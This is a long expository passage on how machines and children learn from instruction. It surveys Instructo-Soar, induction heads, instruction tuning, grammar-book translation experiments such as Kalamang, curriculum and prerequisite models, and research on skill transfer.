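An unknown word is the easiest failure to repair if the learner can still parse the sentence, because it can ask what the word means. An unfamiliar kind of sentence is harder. Instructo-Soar can't handle an order to take dynamite next door by the route that stays farthest from a heater, and instruction can't fix this because the system can't learn new grammar. It also can't learn to dance, because it defines every action by the change it makes to the world, and a dance may leave the room unchanged.

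Some rules are too narrow when first learned. When Mohan and colleagues' robot saw its first example of "left of", the two objects were exactly level, so it treated being level as part of the meaning. Two more examples, with the object a little nearer or farther away, corrected this.

Over-general rules are more dangerous because they don't cause an impasse. A robot that wrongly believes it can pick up blocks of any size has no reason to ask for help with a large one. Someone else has to notice the mistake, and in Instructo-Soar the teacher can't interrupt to point it out. The program does show the teacher its guessed rules before storing them, which catches some errors if the teacher checks them carefully.

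A robot can resolve an ambiguous reference by asking the teacher. If the teacher says "the block" and there are several, Mohan and colleagues' robot can ask which one, and the teacher can answer "the one in the pantry" or click on it in the camera image. *SIL* (Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues, 2025) combined pretrained models with a shared record of what the person and the robot each believe about the task, so that the robot could ask for clarification or suggest changes to the plan. The system completed 90.4% of its tasks.

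### What children bring to a lesson

Children are good at working out what a teacher is referring to. In experiments in the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin looked at a new toy and named it while the child was looking at a different one. By about 18 months, children checked where she was looking and attached the word to her toy instead of their own. This shared attention lets a child identify which object the teacher means, as a mouse click does for a computer.

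Parents rely on children's willingness to follow along. Huffman and Laird cite a 1979 study by James Wertsch, who observed that adults give children instructions the children don't understand and then guide them through the actions. Instructo-Soar learns to pick up a block in the same way.

Children also imitate, and they seem to be selective about it. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the babies later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did. Those babies apparently assumed she had used her head because her hands were occupied. Other researchers have suggested that the blanket distracted the babies.

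Gergely Csibra and György Gergely went further in their 2009 theory of natural pedagogy, proposing that human babies are born ready to be taught. Eye contact, the baby's own name and the singsong voice adults use with babies all signal that a lesson is coming. The baby then looks for what the adult is referring to and expects to learn about that kind of thing, not just the object in front of it. This expectation would help the baby get a general rule from a single case, a problem that Instructo-Soar solves by replaying its lessons.

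The evidence is mixed. In 2008, Atsushi Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in the voice adults use with babies. But when Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues tested 94 six-month-olds in 2018, the babies followed the adult's gaze with or without these signals. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that the signals may work just by attracting attention, and that babies could learn to value them because pleasant things tend to follow.

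Even if babies are born with these responses, a pupil can learn without those particular signals. Turing gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand. He concluded that education requires only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. However, Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so she did not start from nothing.

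## Getting the ability to follow instruction from training

Unlike Instructo-Soar and Rosie, today's language models acquire their interpreters in training, from a starting point that includes no knowledge of any language.

### What a transformer has before training

The designers of a transformer give it four main things:

- A form of representation: the network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position.
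- Attention, which lets the network combine information from different places in the text. At each position, it works out how relevant every earlier position is and takes a weighted average of what it finds there.
- An objective, which is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next.
- An optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights to do better on that objective.

The numbers that represent each word usually start out random, so they don't reflect that "dog" is more like "cat" than like "although". The network also hasn't learned that a question calls for an answer. It has no procedure for finding something earlier in the text and reusing it, although attention provides the parts from which training can build one.

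### How an induction head works

One such procedure is a circuit called an induction head. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some others, then A again. A might be a character's first name and B the surname. A network with an induction head predicts that B comes next, as follows:

1. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which carry out attention separately. At every position, a head in an early layer copies the identity of the previous token. The representation of B now includes the fact that A came just before it.
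2. When the network reaches the second A, a head in a later layer searches for a position whose previous token was A.
3. The position of B matches, so most of this head's attention goes there.
4. The head copies the identity of B into the prediction, which makes B more probable.

This works even if the network never saw A and B together in training, because the weights contain only the procedure and the names come from the text.

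*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly during training, and that in-context learning improves at the same time. No scheduled change in the training settings explains the timing, and small models trained on different data went through the same change. But afterwards, the models were worse at predicting what came next when a repeated token was followed by something different from the first time.

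An induction head only copies, but a looser version could classify new examples. Given several labeled pictures and a new one, a network could find the most similar labeled picture and copy its label.

### Which training data produce in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied a task of this kind in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A transformer saw eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. In the test, the researchers used two characters the network had never seen and gave each a random label, so only the eight examples could help.

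The network learned to use the examples only if its training data had two properties. The data had to be bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in the same sequence. It also had to contain many different characters, so that each was rare overall. Performance improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. A network can store the labels of a few common characters in its weights, but for a rare one it does better by using the examples in the sequence. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, a surname may appear hundreds of times in one novel and almost nowhere else.

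At first, the networks either memorized labels or learned from the examples, but did not do both well. They did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions that words have in natural language.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied how a network can fail to learn the general procedure. They trained transformers on A B ... A sequences that always had equal numbers of irrelevant tokens before the first A and between B and the second A. If that number is always three, B is always in position 5 and the second A in position 9. The network can then get every training example right by copying the token in position 5. In a test sequence with one irrelevant token at the start and five in the middle, B is in position 3, so the network copies the wrong token.

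Varying the number of irrelevant tokens makes the shortcut harder to learn. With three tokens the network must link position 9 to position 5, with four it must link position 11 to position 6, and so on. Each link gets only part of the training, while every sequence strengthens the same induction head. Kawata and colleagues measure this variety with a ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the proportion of training sequences with ℓ irrelevant tokens in each gap. R is 1 if all the sequences have the same length, and about 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be any integer from 3 to 8. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer learns the induction head if R is below a certain threshold and takes the shortcut if R is well above it. The threshold is lower when more tokens can serve as A, because the training for the induction head is then divided among them. They gave this network the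 identity of the token before each one, since a single layer can't normally perform both steps of an induction head. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, though less sharply.

The small transformers that failed to learn that names go with shapes may have had this problem. In one version of that experiment, Cacioli made texture, not shape, the constant feature for some nouns. The models learned the sentence pattern rather than the link between noun and texture. They chose the right texture at least 98% of the time when the noun appeared in its usual sentence, but no more than 24% of the time when it appeared alone.

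### Whether other architectures can do it

A transformer keeps every earlier token available, up to a maximum length, while a recurrent network compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. Chan and colleagues tried recurrent networks with as many weights as their transformers, and none learned from the examples in its input.

Newer recurrent designs have superseded that result. State-space models, such as Mamba, also have a fixed-size memory, but they can learn in context. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) studies how a trained Mamba fits a line to pairs of numbers in its input. As the title indicates, the model roughly adjusts its estimate a little after each pair.

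Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, worked out which parts of such tasks suit each architecture. State-space models are better at keeping a running estimate, at least in the simplest versions of both architectures. They also need less memory to combine evidence from fixed positions. Attention is far better at finding an earlier item by its content, as an induction head does. To do as well, a state-space model must be exponentially wider, because it has to keep every item it might need separate in its memory. Experiments with Mamba-2 and standard transformers followed the same pattern. In-context learning therefore doesn't require built-in attention, but a learner without it may struggle with lessons that require looking up many separate facts.

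### From continuing a text to following an instruction

A network trained only to predict text may continue an instruction instead of obeying it. Given "Write a thank-you letter to your aunt", it might add "and tidy your room when you've finished".

Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good responses. It can use the same objective and optimizer as pre-training, and it may not need much data. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues tuned a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes this as enough to make a model respond to users as intended. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and tuning mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

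A thousand examples can't teach a network French, cooking and tax law, so most of the knowledge in a tuned model must come from pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes two further kinds of evidence. Researchers can adapt a pretrained model to difficult tasks by changing only a few of its weights, or just by writing a better prompt. Prompting is the strongest evidence that an ability was already there, because it leaves the network unchanged.

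Models can also follow some instructions without any tuning, as John Hewitt and colleagues found in 2024. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this with descriptions of invented languages that break the usual patterns of English. They gave no examples, so a model that only imitated familiar text would tend to get the answers wrong. They ran each model 50 times on each rule. Most models followed most of the rules to some extent, and some translations were exactly right. Translations from a version of Llama without instruction tuning also shifted toward what the rules required, though less than those from the other models.

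Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a lot of further training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* reports that much of the difference between a pretrained model and its tuned version is in a narrow set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning is less superficial.

Whether tuning creates an ability or reveals it is therefore partly a matter of degree, and Rule and Piantadosi's way of measuring concepts is well suited to measuring that degree. If a pretrained model needs only a few more bits of information to do a task, and an untrained one would need millions, then pretraining supplied nearly all of the ability. This seems to be true of the ability to respond to a request, but other abilities may need much more from tuning.

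### Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

A model that follows instructions may still be unable to learn from an explanation. One way to test this is to give it a grammar book for a language it doesn't know. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. They compared the models' translations with those of a person who had the same materials and did not speak Kalamang. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models of 2023 and 2024 learned a good deal but did not match the person.

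The book is about 500 pages long and contains more than a thousand example sentences with translations. A model could therefore do well by using the examples and ignoring the explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the examples and explanations separately by giving different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and asking it to translate 100 sentences. The table gives chrF++ scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the letters and words of a translation overlap with a reference translation.

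| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book's words. Adding them to the examples made almost no difference to translation into English. It seemed to help with translation into Kalamang, but the examples alone scored 33.7 when the researchers formatted them neatly with word-by-word glosses. Across all the prompts, the score depended closely on how many words from the test sentences appeared in the prompt. The explanations may therefore have helped mainly by adding Kalamang words to the prompt.

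The explanations were no more helpful for two better-known languages. In Nepali, the book hardly changed the scores. For translation from English into Guarani, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone gave 25.8. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the Kalamang examples in an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse than Gemini for translation into English.

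Aycock and colleagues found that stated grammar helped somewhat in other tasks. They replaced the book's explanations with a structured list of facts about the language, such as its word order. Adding this list to the examples made Gemini up to three percentage points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It also slightly raised Gemini's score at labeling the parts of words, from 45.4% to 46.1%, whereas the whole book lowered that score to 40.1%.

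The experiment shows that Gemini 1.5 Flash got little from these explanations, but it was not an ideal test of explanation in general. The book was written for linguists, not learners. Removing the examples may also have made the explanations hard to follow, like a geometry textbook without its diagrams.

### Testing explanations with invented languages

*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes a test in which the explanations mattered more. The researchers made new languages by enciphering French and Latin in a way that kept the grammar regular but hid the original words. In half of the French items, they also reversed the letters. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the dictionary entries it needed, along with either a passage from a grammar book or only the example sentences from that passage. Most of the words to be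 translated did not appear in the examples, so the model had to apply a rule to them.

The table shows how often the model's translations from English were exactly right when it reasoned in writing first. With the dictionary entries alone, it got none right. The last column gives its scores after the researchers tuned it on about 5,000 similar problems, most with the reasoning written out.

| Example of what it had to translate | Examples only | Grammar passage | Grammar passage, after tuning |
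|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The corals | 15% | 66% | 98% |
| The new games (masculine) | 2.5% | 31% | 95% |
| The pretty houses (feminine) | 0% | 3% | 91% |
| We would choose | 6% | 20% | 76% |
| The crosses that we chose | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Latin-based sentences (average) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Explanations clearly helped with the simplest rules, so even this small model could learn something from a statement of grammar. It did badly when it had to combine rules. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so for "pretty houses" the model had to make the adjective feminine and then plural. That extra step cut its score from 31% to 3%.

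Tuning greatly improved translation from English into the French-based languages, even though every test item used a new cipher. It did not help with the Latin-based languages, which the researchers had left out of the tuning. In translation from the invented languages into English, the average score on Latin fell from about 10% to about 1%. Tuning seems to have taught the model how to apply French kinds of rules. If it had only revealed a general ability to use grammar books, it should have helped with Latin too.

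Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5 without giving it any examples. They generated pairs of languages with random vocabularies and gave GPT-5 a formal grammar that covered both. For example, the verb might come before its object in the first language and after it in the second, and "rutsal" in the first might become "bodnodfuwtad" in the second. GPT-5 then had to translate a sentence exactly. This is close to the zib test, because the rules were new and GPT-5 could get the answer only from the lesson.

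GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and it also fell as the sentences got longer. Differences in word order between the two languages caused no difficulty. Most mistakes were words that GPT-5 mistranslated, left untranslated or omitted. It could apply the grammar rules but lost track of a large vocabulary. A model that can run code could presumably avoid many of these mistakes by writing a program to look up the words.

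An unfamiliar script was a separate obstacle. When the second language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got nothing right, even with the smallest grammars. The rules were no harder, so the model must have had trouble producing the characters.

A word list is also a form of explicit instruction, and it helps most when the learner knows few of the words. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 existing invented languages. Some, such as Interlingua, take their vocabulary from natural languages, while others, such as Klingon, have words made from scratch. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the chrF++ score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, by an average of 9.8 points when it translated from languages with made-from-scratch words and 5.1 points when it translated from the others.

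### Longer lessons on many subjects

Real instruction is often longer than a rule of grammar and covers more than language. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 lessons and 1,899 tasks based on them. The lessons included the laws of a fictional country, the rules of new games and the manual for a drone delivery system. They averaged about 10,000 tokens, and the longest had 65,000. Without the lesson, a model could solve fewer than 1% of the tasks.

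With the lesson, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks in CL-bench, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The standard is demanding, since the experts wrote an average of 16.6 checks for each task. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can learn from a lesson.

The ten models did no better with examples than with explanations. They did worst on lessons that required them to discover laws from data or work within a simulation, solving 11.8% of those tasks. Those lessons were also the longest, which may explain part of the difference. But together with GPT-5's success on small grammars, the result suggests that the advantage of examples in the Kalamang experiment does not hold for language models in general.

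The models' failures were not mainly due to gaps in the lessons either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the lesson or the task, and 71.6% to explicit statements. Twelve methods meant to help models learn from such material did only slightly better than putting the whole lesson in the prompt. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from models ignoring something in the lesson. Some lessons deliberately changed familiar facts or definitions, so what a model had learned in pretraining could lead it to the wrong answer.

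A teacher can find out why a model fails a task by giving it only the relevant rule from the lesson. If the model then solves the task, it can apply the rule but failed to find or use it in the full lesson. If it still fails, the teacher can try the same rule with invented names, so that the rule doesn't conflict with anything the model learned earlier.

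## Ordering lessons so that each can use the last

A lesson can also fail because it relies on something the learner has not learned yet. For example, GPT-4o-mini did much worse on invented-language phrases that needed an extra step. A human teacher would probably teach that step separately and then return to the harder phrases. That works only if the learner keeps the earlier lesson in a form it can use in the later one.

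### When a lesson is noise

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) gives a simple model of prerequisites. In this model, a "mind" is any learner with a set of starting concepts and a set of rules that determine which concepts unlock others. The rules describe how the learner is built. The learner need not be able to state them, and a teacher cannot change them.

In Taşkesen's main example, the learner starts with counting and has three rules:

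- Counting unlocks addition.
- Addition unlocks arrays (objects laid out in rows and columns).
- Addition and arrays together unlock multiplication.

To find everything this learner could ever be taught, we apply the rules again and again until nothing new appears:

{counting} → {counting, addition} → {counting, addition, arrays} → {counting, addition, arrays, multiplication}

Another pass adds nothing, so the last set is the closure of the starting set. No course of lessons can teach this learner a concept outside the closure. Taşkesen's example is someone blind from birth, who can learn the wavelengths of purple light and which objects are purple, but not what purple looks like. If the arithmetic learner started without counting, none of its rules would ever apply and it could learn nothing.

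Each lesson in the model is about one concept, which the learner acquires if it already has the prerequisites. Otherwise the lesson is noise, in the sense that the learner receives the same blank signal whatever the lesson contained. Ten different explanations of multiplication, for example, are all alike to someone who can only count. In another of Taşkesen's examples, four advanced concepts share one prerequisite. Lessons on the four are indistinguishable until the learner has it, so the best first lesson is on the prerequisite, even though the learner can't tell from it which of the four is coming.

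Multiplication is three steps from counting, and each lesson adds at most one concept. A pupil who can only count therefore needs at least three lessons to learn multiplication, whoever the teacher is, and three in the right order are always enough. This matters when teaching time is scarce. If a school has 20 lessons to divide among ten such pupils, giving each pupil two would teach nobody multiplication, while giving six pupils three each would teach it to all six.

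The jump from zero to certainty depends on assuming that a lesson either works perfectly or does nothing. Suppose instead that a lesson the pupil is ready for works 80% of the time, and the teacher repeats it when it fails. The chance of reaching multiplication is still zero after two lessons, but 51% after three, 82% after four and 94% after five. The model also assumes that a learner cannot save a lesson for later. Taşkesen points out that a student may copy down a formula and understand it after learning the prerequisites, which would make badly ordered lessons less wasteful.

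Learners can also need different orders. Taşkesen describes a visual learner who can learn arrays after counting, but addition only after arrays. Another learner needs addition before arrays. Each needs three lessons alone, but a class with both needs four: addition, arrays, addition again and multiplication. Taşkesen proves that for k kinds of learner who each need L lessons, a shared course may need k(L − 1) + 1 lessons. Ten kinds of learner who could each finish in 20 lessons might need 191 together.

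In machine learning, "curriculum" usually means presenting training examples from easy to hard. The early examples often help without being strictly necessary. For instance, language models learned English faster after training on brackets first, but they could also learn it without them. The term "strict prerequisite" better fits a concept that a later lesson explicitly uses, as a definition of multiplication uses addition.

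### Teaching arithmetic to a machine with an empty library

Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026), in *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, put such a course into practice. They asked how little a learner needs at the start to discover reusable recursive programs, which are programs that call themselves. Their Minimalist Machine writes its programs in a restricted form of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Everything it learns has to take one of these forms:

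| Form | What it can express |
|---|---|
| `p` | A symbol, such as zero |
| `p((X,Y))` | X is related to Y |
| `p(((X,Y),Y))` | A pair is related to its second member |
| `p(((Y,X),Y))` | A pair is related to its first member |
| `p((X,Y)) :- q((V0,V1)), r((V2,V3))` | X is related to Y if two other relations hold |

The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma after q's brackets means "and". The first four forms are facts, in which known symbols can replace X and Y. The last is a rule. Each of V0 to V3 stands for X, Y or Z, the only three variables the machine has. The relations q and r can be any that the machine has already learned. They can also be p itself, which makes the rule recursive, so the machine needs no special form for recursion.

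The machine's library of learned symbols is empty at first. In each lesson, the teacher supplies a name and some labeled examples, such as "1 and 1 make 2" (true) and "1 and 2 make 4" (false). The machine tries candidate facts and then candidate rules, in a fixed order, and stores the first one that gets every example right. Later rules can use the new name.

The curriculum loosely follows primary school. The machine first learns to pick out parts of a pair, to check whether two pairs share a part, and to rearrange parts. Then come the number words and the relation between each number and the next. Before addition, it learns to move one unit from the second number in a pair to the first:

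`transfer_one((X,Y)) :- map_next_first((X,Y)), map_next_second((Y,X))`

Here X and Y are themselves pairs of numbers. The first condition makes Y's first number one more than X's. The second condition swaps X and Y, so it makes Y's second number one less than X's. For example, if X is (2, 3), Y is (3, 2).

Addition then takes two statements, which in the machine's notation amount to:

`add(((Y,zero),Y))`

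`add((X,Y)) :- transfer_one((X,Z)), add((Z,Y))`

The fact is that a number plus zero is that number. The rule is to move one unit from the second number to the first, then add the two new numbers. To add 2 and 3, the machine goes from (2, 3) to (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0), and answers 5. A teacher could have stated this same counting-on rule to the counting learner in a sentence.

For multiplication, the teacher introduces containers. The machine treats 3 × 2 as three containers that hold two units each, with no loose units, and opens one container at a time:

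| State | Closed containers | Units in each | Loose units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `((three,two),zero)` | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| `((two,two),two)` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `((one,two),four)` | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| `((zero,two),six)` | 0 | 2 | 6 |

When no containers are left, the number of loose units is the answer. Division reverses this by packing loose units into containers and counting the containers. Because the programs state relations, the machine can also run multiplication backwards. When asked which numbers multiply to make six, it finds 1 and 6, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 6 and 1.

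### How much of the work the teacher did

The machine found the recursive rule for addition after trying 73 candidates, while several later lessons took around 100,000. Most of this growth comes from the library. With n known symbols, the machine has n + 1 choices for each of the two relations in a rule and 3⁴, or 81, ways to place the variables. This makes 81(n + 1)² possible rules, or 9,801 for ten symbols and 104,976 for 35. Number words add to the total because the machine does not separate them from relations. The right rule for addition must have come very early in the machine's fixed order, since 73 is less than the 81 ways of placing the variables for a single pair of relations. The count is therefore a poor measure of how hard recursion is to discover.

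Although its library was empty, the machine already had pairs, variables, a search procedure and a Prolog interpreter. Two of its four forms for facts are the answers to early lessons on picking out the first and second members of a pair. None of this is specific to arithmetic, though.

The arithmetic came mainly from the teacher. Magiera and colleagues acknowledge that designing a good curriculum shifts much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher, and suggest that this may be why children can learn arithmetic at all. The teacher had to know that moving one unit across is a useful step towards addition, and that containers are a useful way to think about multiplication. The machine then had to find one statement at a time among at most 100,000 or so, which amounts to about 17 bits of information. If the teacher left out a lesson and the machine had to find two statements together,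 it might have to try 10 billion combinations.

The experiment therefore shows that a small, general learner can store and reuse arithmetic that someone has divided into small steps. It is much weaker evidence that such a learner could work out arithmetic from examples of sums alone.

Each new symbol in the library also slows the search in every later lesson, even one on an unrelated subject. A machine that tried only the relevant symbols would search faster, but it would need a way to identify them, much as McCarthy's Advice Taker needed a way to find the few relevant facts. Magiera and colleagues leave this problem for future work, along with the problem of revising what the machine has learned.

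A stored concept must also work on new cases, or later lessons will build on a mistake. *BabyTheorist* (2026) tested this with models that watch objects change and infer a program for the change. Even on tasks with one object and one basic change, a model could explain every example it had seen and still get a new case wrong. One model did this in 23.5% of tasks, another in 8.5%, and a third, NEO, which builds its programs from a shared set of primitives, in 2.4%. Typical mistakes included flipping an object along the wrong axis and shifting its color twice instead of once. The Minimalist Machine runs the same risk because it keeps the first candidate that fits, so its teacher should test each concept on new examples before moving on.

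### Teaching a hard rule in parts

Some rules are short to write down but practically impossible to learn from labeled examples. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no fast method can learn every short yes/no formula from labeled examples. Rivest and Sloan (1988) proved in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* that a teacher can make these formulas learnable by teaching one part per lesson.

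Their example is a simplified version of the US tax rule for who counts as a taxpayer's dependent:

1. The taxpayer provides more than half of the person's support, and the person has not filed a joint return.
2. The person is the taxpayer's child or parent.
3. The person is under 19 or in college.
4. The person's income is below $1,900, and part 2 holds.
5. The person is the taxpayer's child, and part 3 holds.
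6. Part 4 or part 5 holds.
7. Parts 1 and 6 both hold.

Every part joins just two conditions with "and" or "or". There are seven basic facts about each person, any of which a rule can negate, so the learner has 168 candidates for part 1. By part 7 it has 624, because it can also use the six parts it has learned. That makes 2,632 candidates over the whole course. A learner that had to find all seven parts together would have about 570 quadrillion programs to consider, although many of them would be equivalent. (With seven yes/no facts there are only 128 kinds of person, so a learner could memorize this rule. With 50 facts there would be about a quadrillion kinds.)

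In each lesson the teacher labels randomly chosen people according to the current part, then never returns to it. A learner that has learned an earlier part wrongly can feed wrong values into the next one. Rivest and Sloan solve this by having the learner keep every candidate that fits the examples instead of choosing one. The right candidate is always among them, so if they all give the same answer for a person, that answer must be correct. If they disagree, the learner skips that person during training.

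After training, the learner responds to such disagreements with "I don't know". It may say this about a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died. Rivest and Sloan prove that, with enough examples, the learner will probably say this only rarely and will never give a wrong answer. It can also identify which part caused the doubt and ask the teacher for more help with it.

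The teacher has to label each part separately, which gives the learner a lot of help. *Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) extends PAC learning with a teacher who can only hide examples. Here, every label refers to the final concept, such as whether a person is a dependent. To teach the part "under 19 or in college", the teacher divides people into those for whom the part and "dependent" have the same answer and those for whom they have opposite answers. The learner sees only the larger group, so the labels match either the part or its opposite, and the learner stores both.

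Trimbach and Littman argue that this is enough to teach three kinds of rule that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, are too hard for ordinary PAC learning. They are short logical formulas, shallow circuits whose units switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and never return to an earlier state.

They tested the method on strings of ten binary digits. A string was positive if an odd number of four particular digits were 1. This rule is hard to learn because knowing any three of the four digits gives no clue to the answer. With about 100 examples, the taught learner reached 100% accuracy, while seven standard learning programs scored within ten percentage points of guessing. The standard programs had the same examples but no teacher to select from them, so the experiment mainly measures how much a teacher who knows the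 formula can help.

The more parts a rule is divided into, the more accurately the learner must learn each one, because errors can add up. In Trimbach and Littman's analysis, the final error can be as large as the sum of the errors on the parts. To keep it below 10% with seven parts, the learner needs an error below about 1.4% on each. By their bound, that takes 49 times as many examples per part as an error of 10% would.

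### Combining lessons when the need arises

All of these learners need a lesson for each new combination of concepts. A learner with Valiant's third pillar, chaining, can combine concepts without a lesson when a situation requires it. When a rule's conditions match the scene in the Mind's Eye (the working memory of labeled tokens), the rule adds a label, which may allow another rule to apply.

Suppose a visitor to a wildlife park has learned from pictures that animals with tusks are elephants. A ranger has also explained that the footbridge will break if an elephant steps on it. The visitor now sees an animal with tusks stepping onto the bridge. The scene has three tokens: the animal, a tusk that is part of it, and the bridge.

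1. The rule learned from pictures matches the tusk and adds the label "elephant" to the animal.
2. The ranger's rule now matches and adds the label "about to break" to the bridge.

The visitor can still give a warning, even though the pictures showed no bridge and the ranger never mentioned tusks. Order matters here too, because the visitor had to label the animal "elephant" before the ranger's rule could apply. But this time the situation determines the order in which the rules are used, and the visitor could have learned them in either order.

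Mistakes can also accumulate when rules are chained. The rule about tusks would wrongly label a warthog as an elephant. If each rule is right 95% of the time, a two-step conclusion is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time, but a ten-step conclusion only 50%. Valiant also limits the Mind's Eye to a fixed number of tokens, loosely like the seven or so items that people can hold in mind, so a designer has to decide which tokens the system should clear between scenes. A system that clears the wrong one could have every rule it needs and still fail to reach the conclusion.

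### Reusing parts of a skill

In Taşkesen's model a learner either has a concept or doesn't, but people can also reuse part of a skill. Someone who knows one text editor learns another faster, even if the two have different commands. The cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen proposed in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013) that this happens because different skills are made from the same very small operations.

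Taatgen's model extends ACT-R, a cognitive architecture like Soar. The model holds information in a few dozen slots, which serve functions such as vision, memory and speech. Its primitive operations only compare the contents of slots or copy something from one slot to another. There are 504 for copying and more than 1,100 for comparing, and none refers to any particular content. The instructions for a task are lists of these operations, together with specifics such as which key to press.

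At first the model has to look up each operation in memory before performing it. When one operation repeatedly follows another, the model merges the two into a single step, and it can then merge these larger steps. Many of the merged steps contain nothing specific to the task, so other tasks can use them.

Taatgen illustrates this with counting from 2 to 5. The model looks up the number after 2, checks whether it has reached 5, and if not, says the number and repeats. To answer "Is a canary an animal?", it looks up what a canary is, finds "bird", checks whether it has reached "animal", and looks up what a bird is. Both tasks use nearly the same loop, so a model that has learned to count needs less practice to answer such questions.

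Taatgen tested the theory against a 1985 experiment in which the psychologists Singley and Anderson had people edit text for three hours a day over six days. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, worked on one line at a time, while the third, Emacs, showed a full page. Some people switched editors partway through. Beginners took 115 seconds per edit on their first day with ED. On the third day, people who had just switched to ED after two days of EDT took 46 seconds, and people who had used ED from the start took 44. Two days of practice with EDT therefore gave 69 of the 71 seconds of improvement that two days with ED gave, a transfer of 97%.

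Singley and Anderson predicted transfer by counting how many if-then rules two text editors had in common. The table compares their predictions and Taatgen's with the results for the time people spent planning each edit.

| Stage | Switch | People | Shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving to the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
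| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Editing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

(A figure above 100% means that people who switched did slightly better than those who had used the same editor throughout.)

Taatgen's model does much better on the switch to Emacs, where few rules are identical but many share parts. For example, deleting a line takes a different key in each editor, but the pattern of checking the instruction, pressing a key and moving on is the same. Someone who has mastered the pattern only has to learn the new key. The model also predicts that transfer falls with long practice, because the learner moves from general patterns to rules specific to one editor.

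However, some of the overlap comes from how Taatgen built the model. Taatgen wrote the instructions for each editor by hand, and the program reorders the steps of a new skill to match old ones as closely as possible. Taatgen argues that people try to do the same. Complete reuse has still proved difficult. In *Obstacles to the skill-based approach*, Hoekstra, Taatgen and Martens blame inflexible working memory, rigid selection of goals, and a requirement that all of a skill's conditions hold before the system can use it.

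The evidence is weaker for transfer between tasks that look nothing alike. Taatgen modeled two experiments in which training on one demanding task improved performance on quite different ones, but also cited a large study that found no such transfer and several failed attempts to replicate an earlier success. *Training and Transfer of Cue Updating in Older Adults Is Limited* reports that practicing switching between tasks did not help older adults with another task that seemed to need the same skill. This may be because the practice used letters as cues and the other task used pictures.

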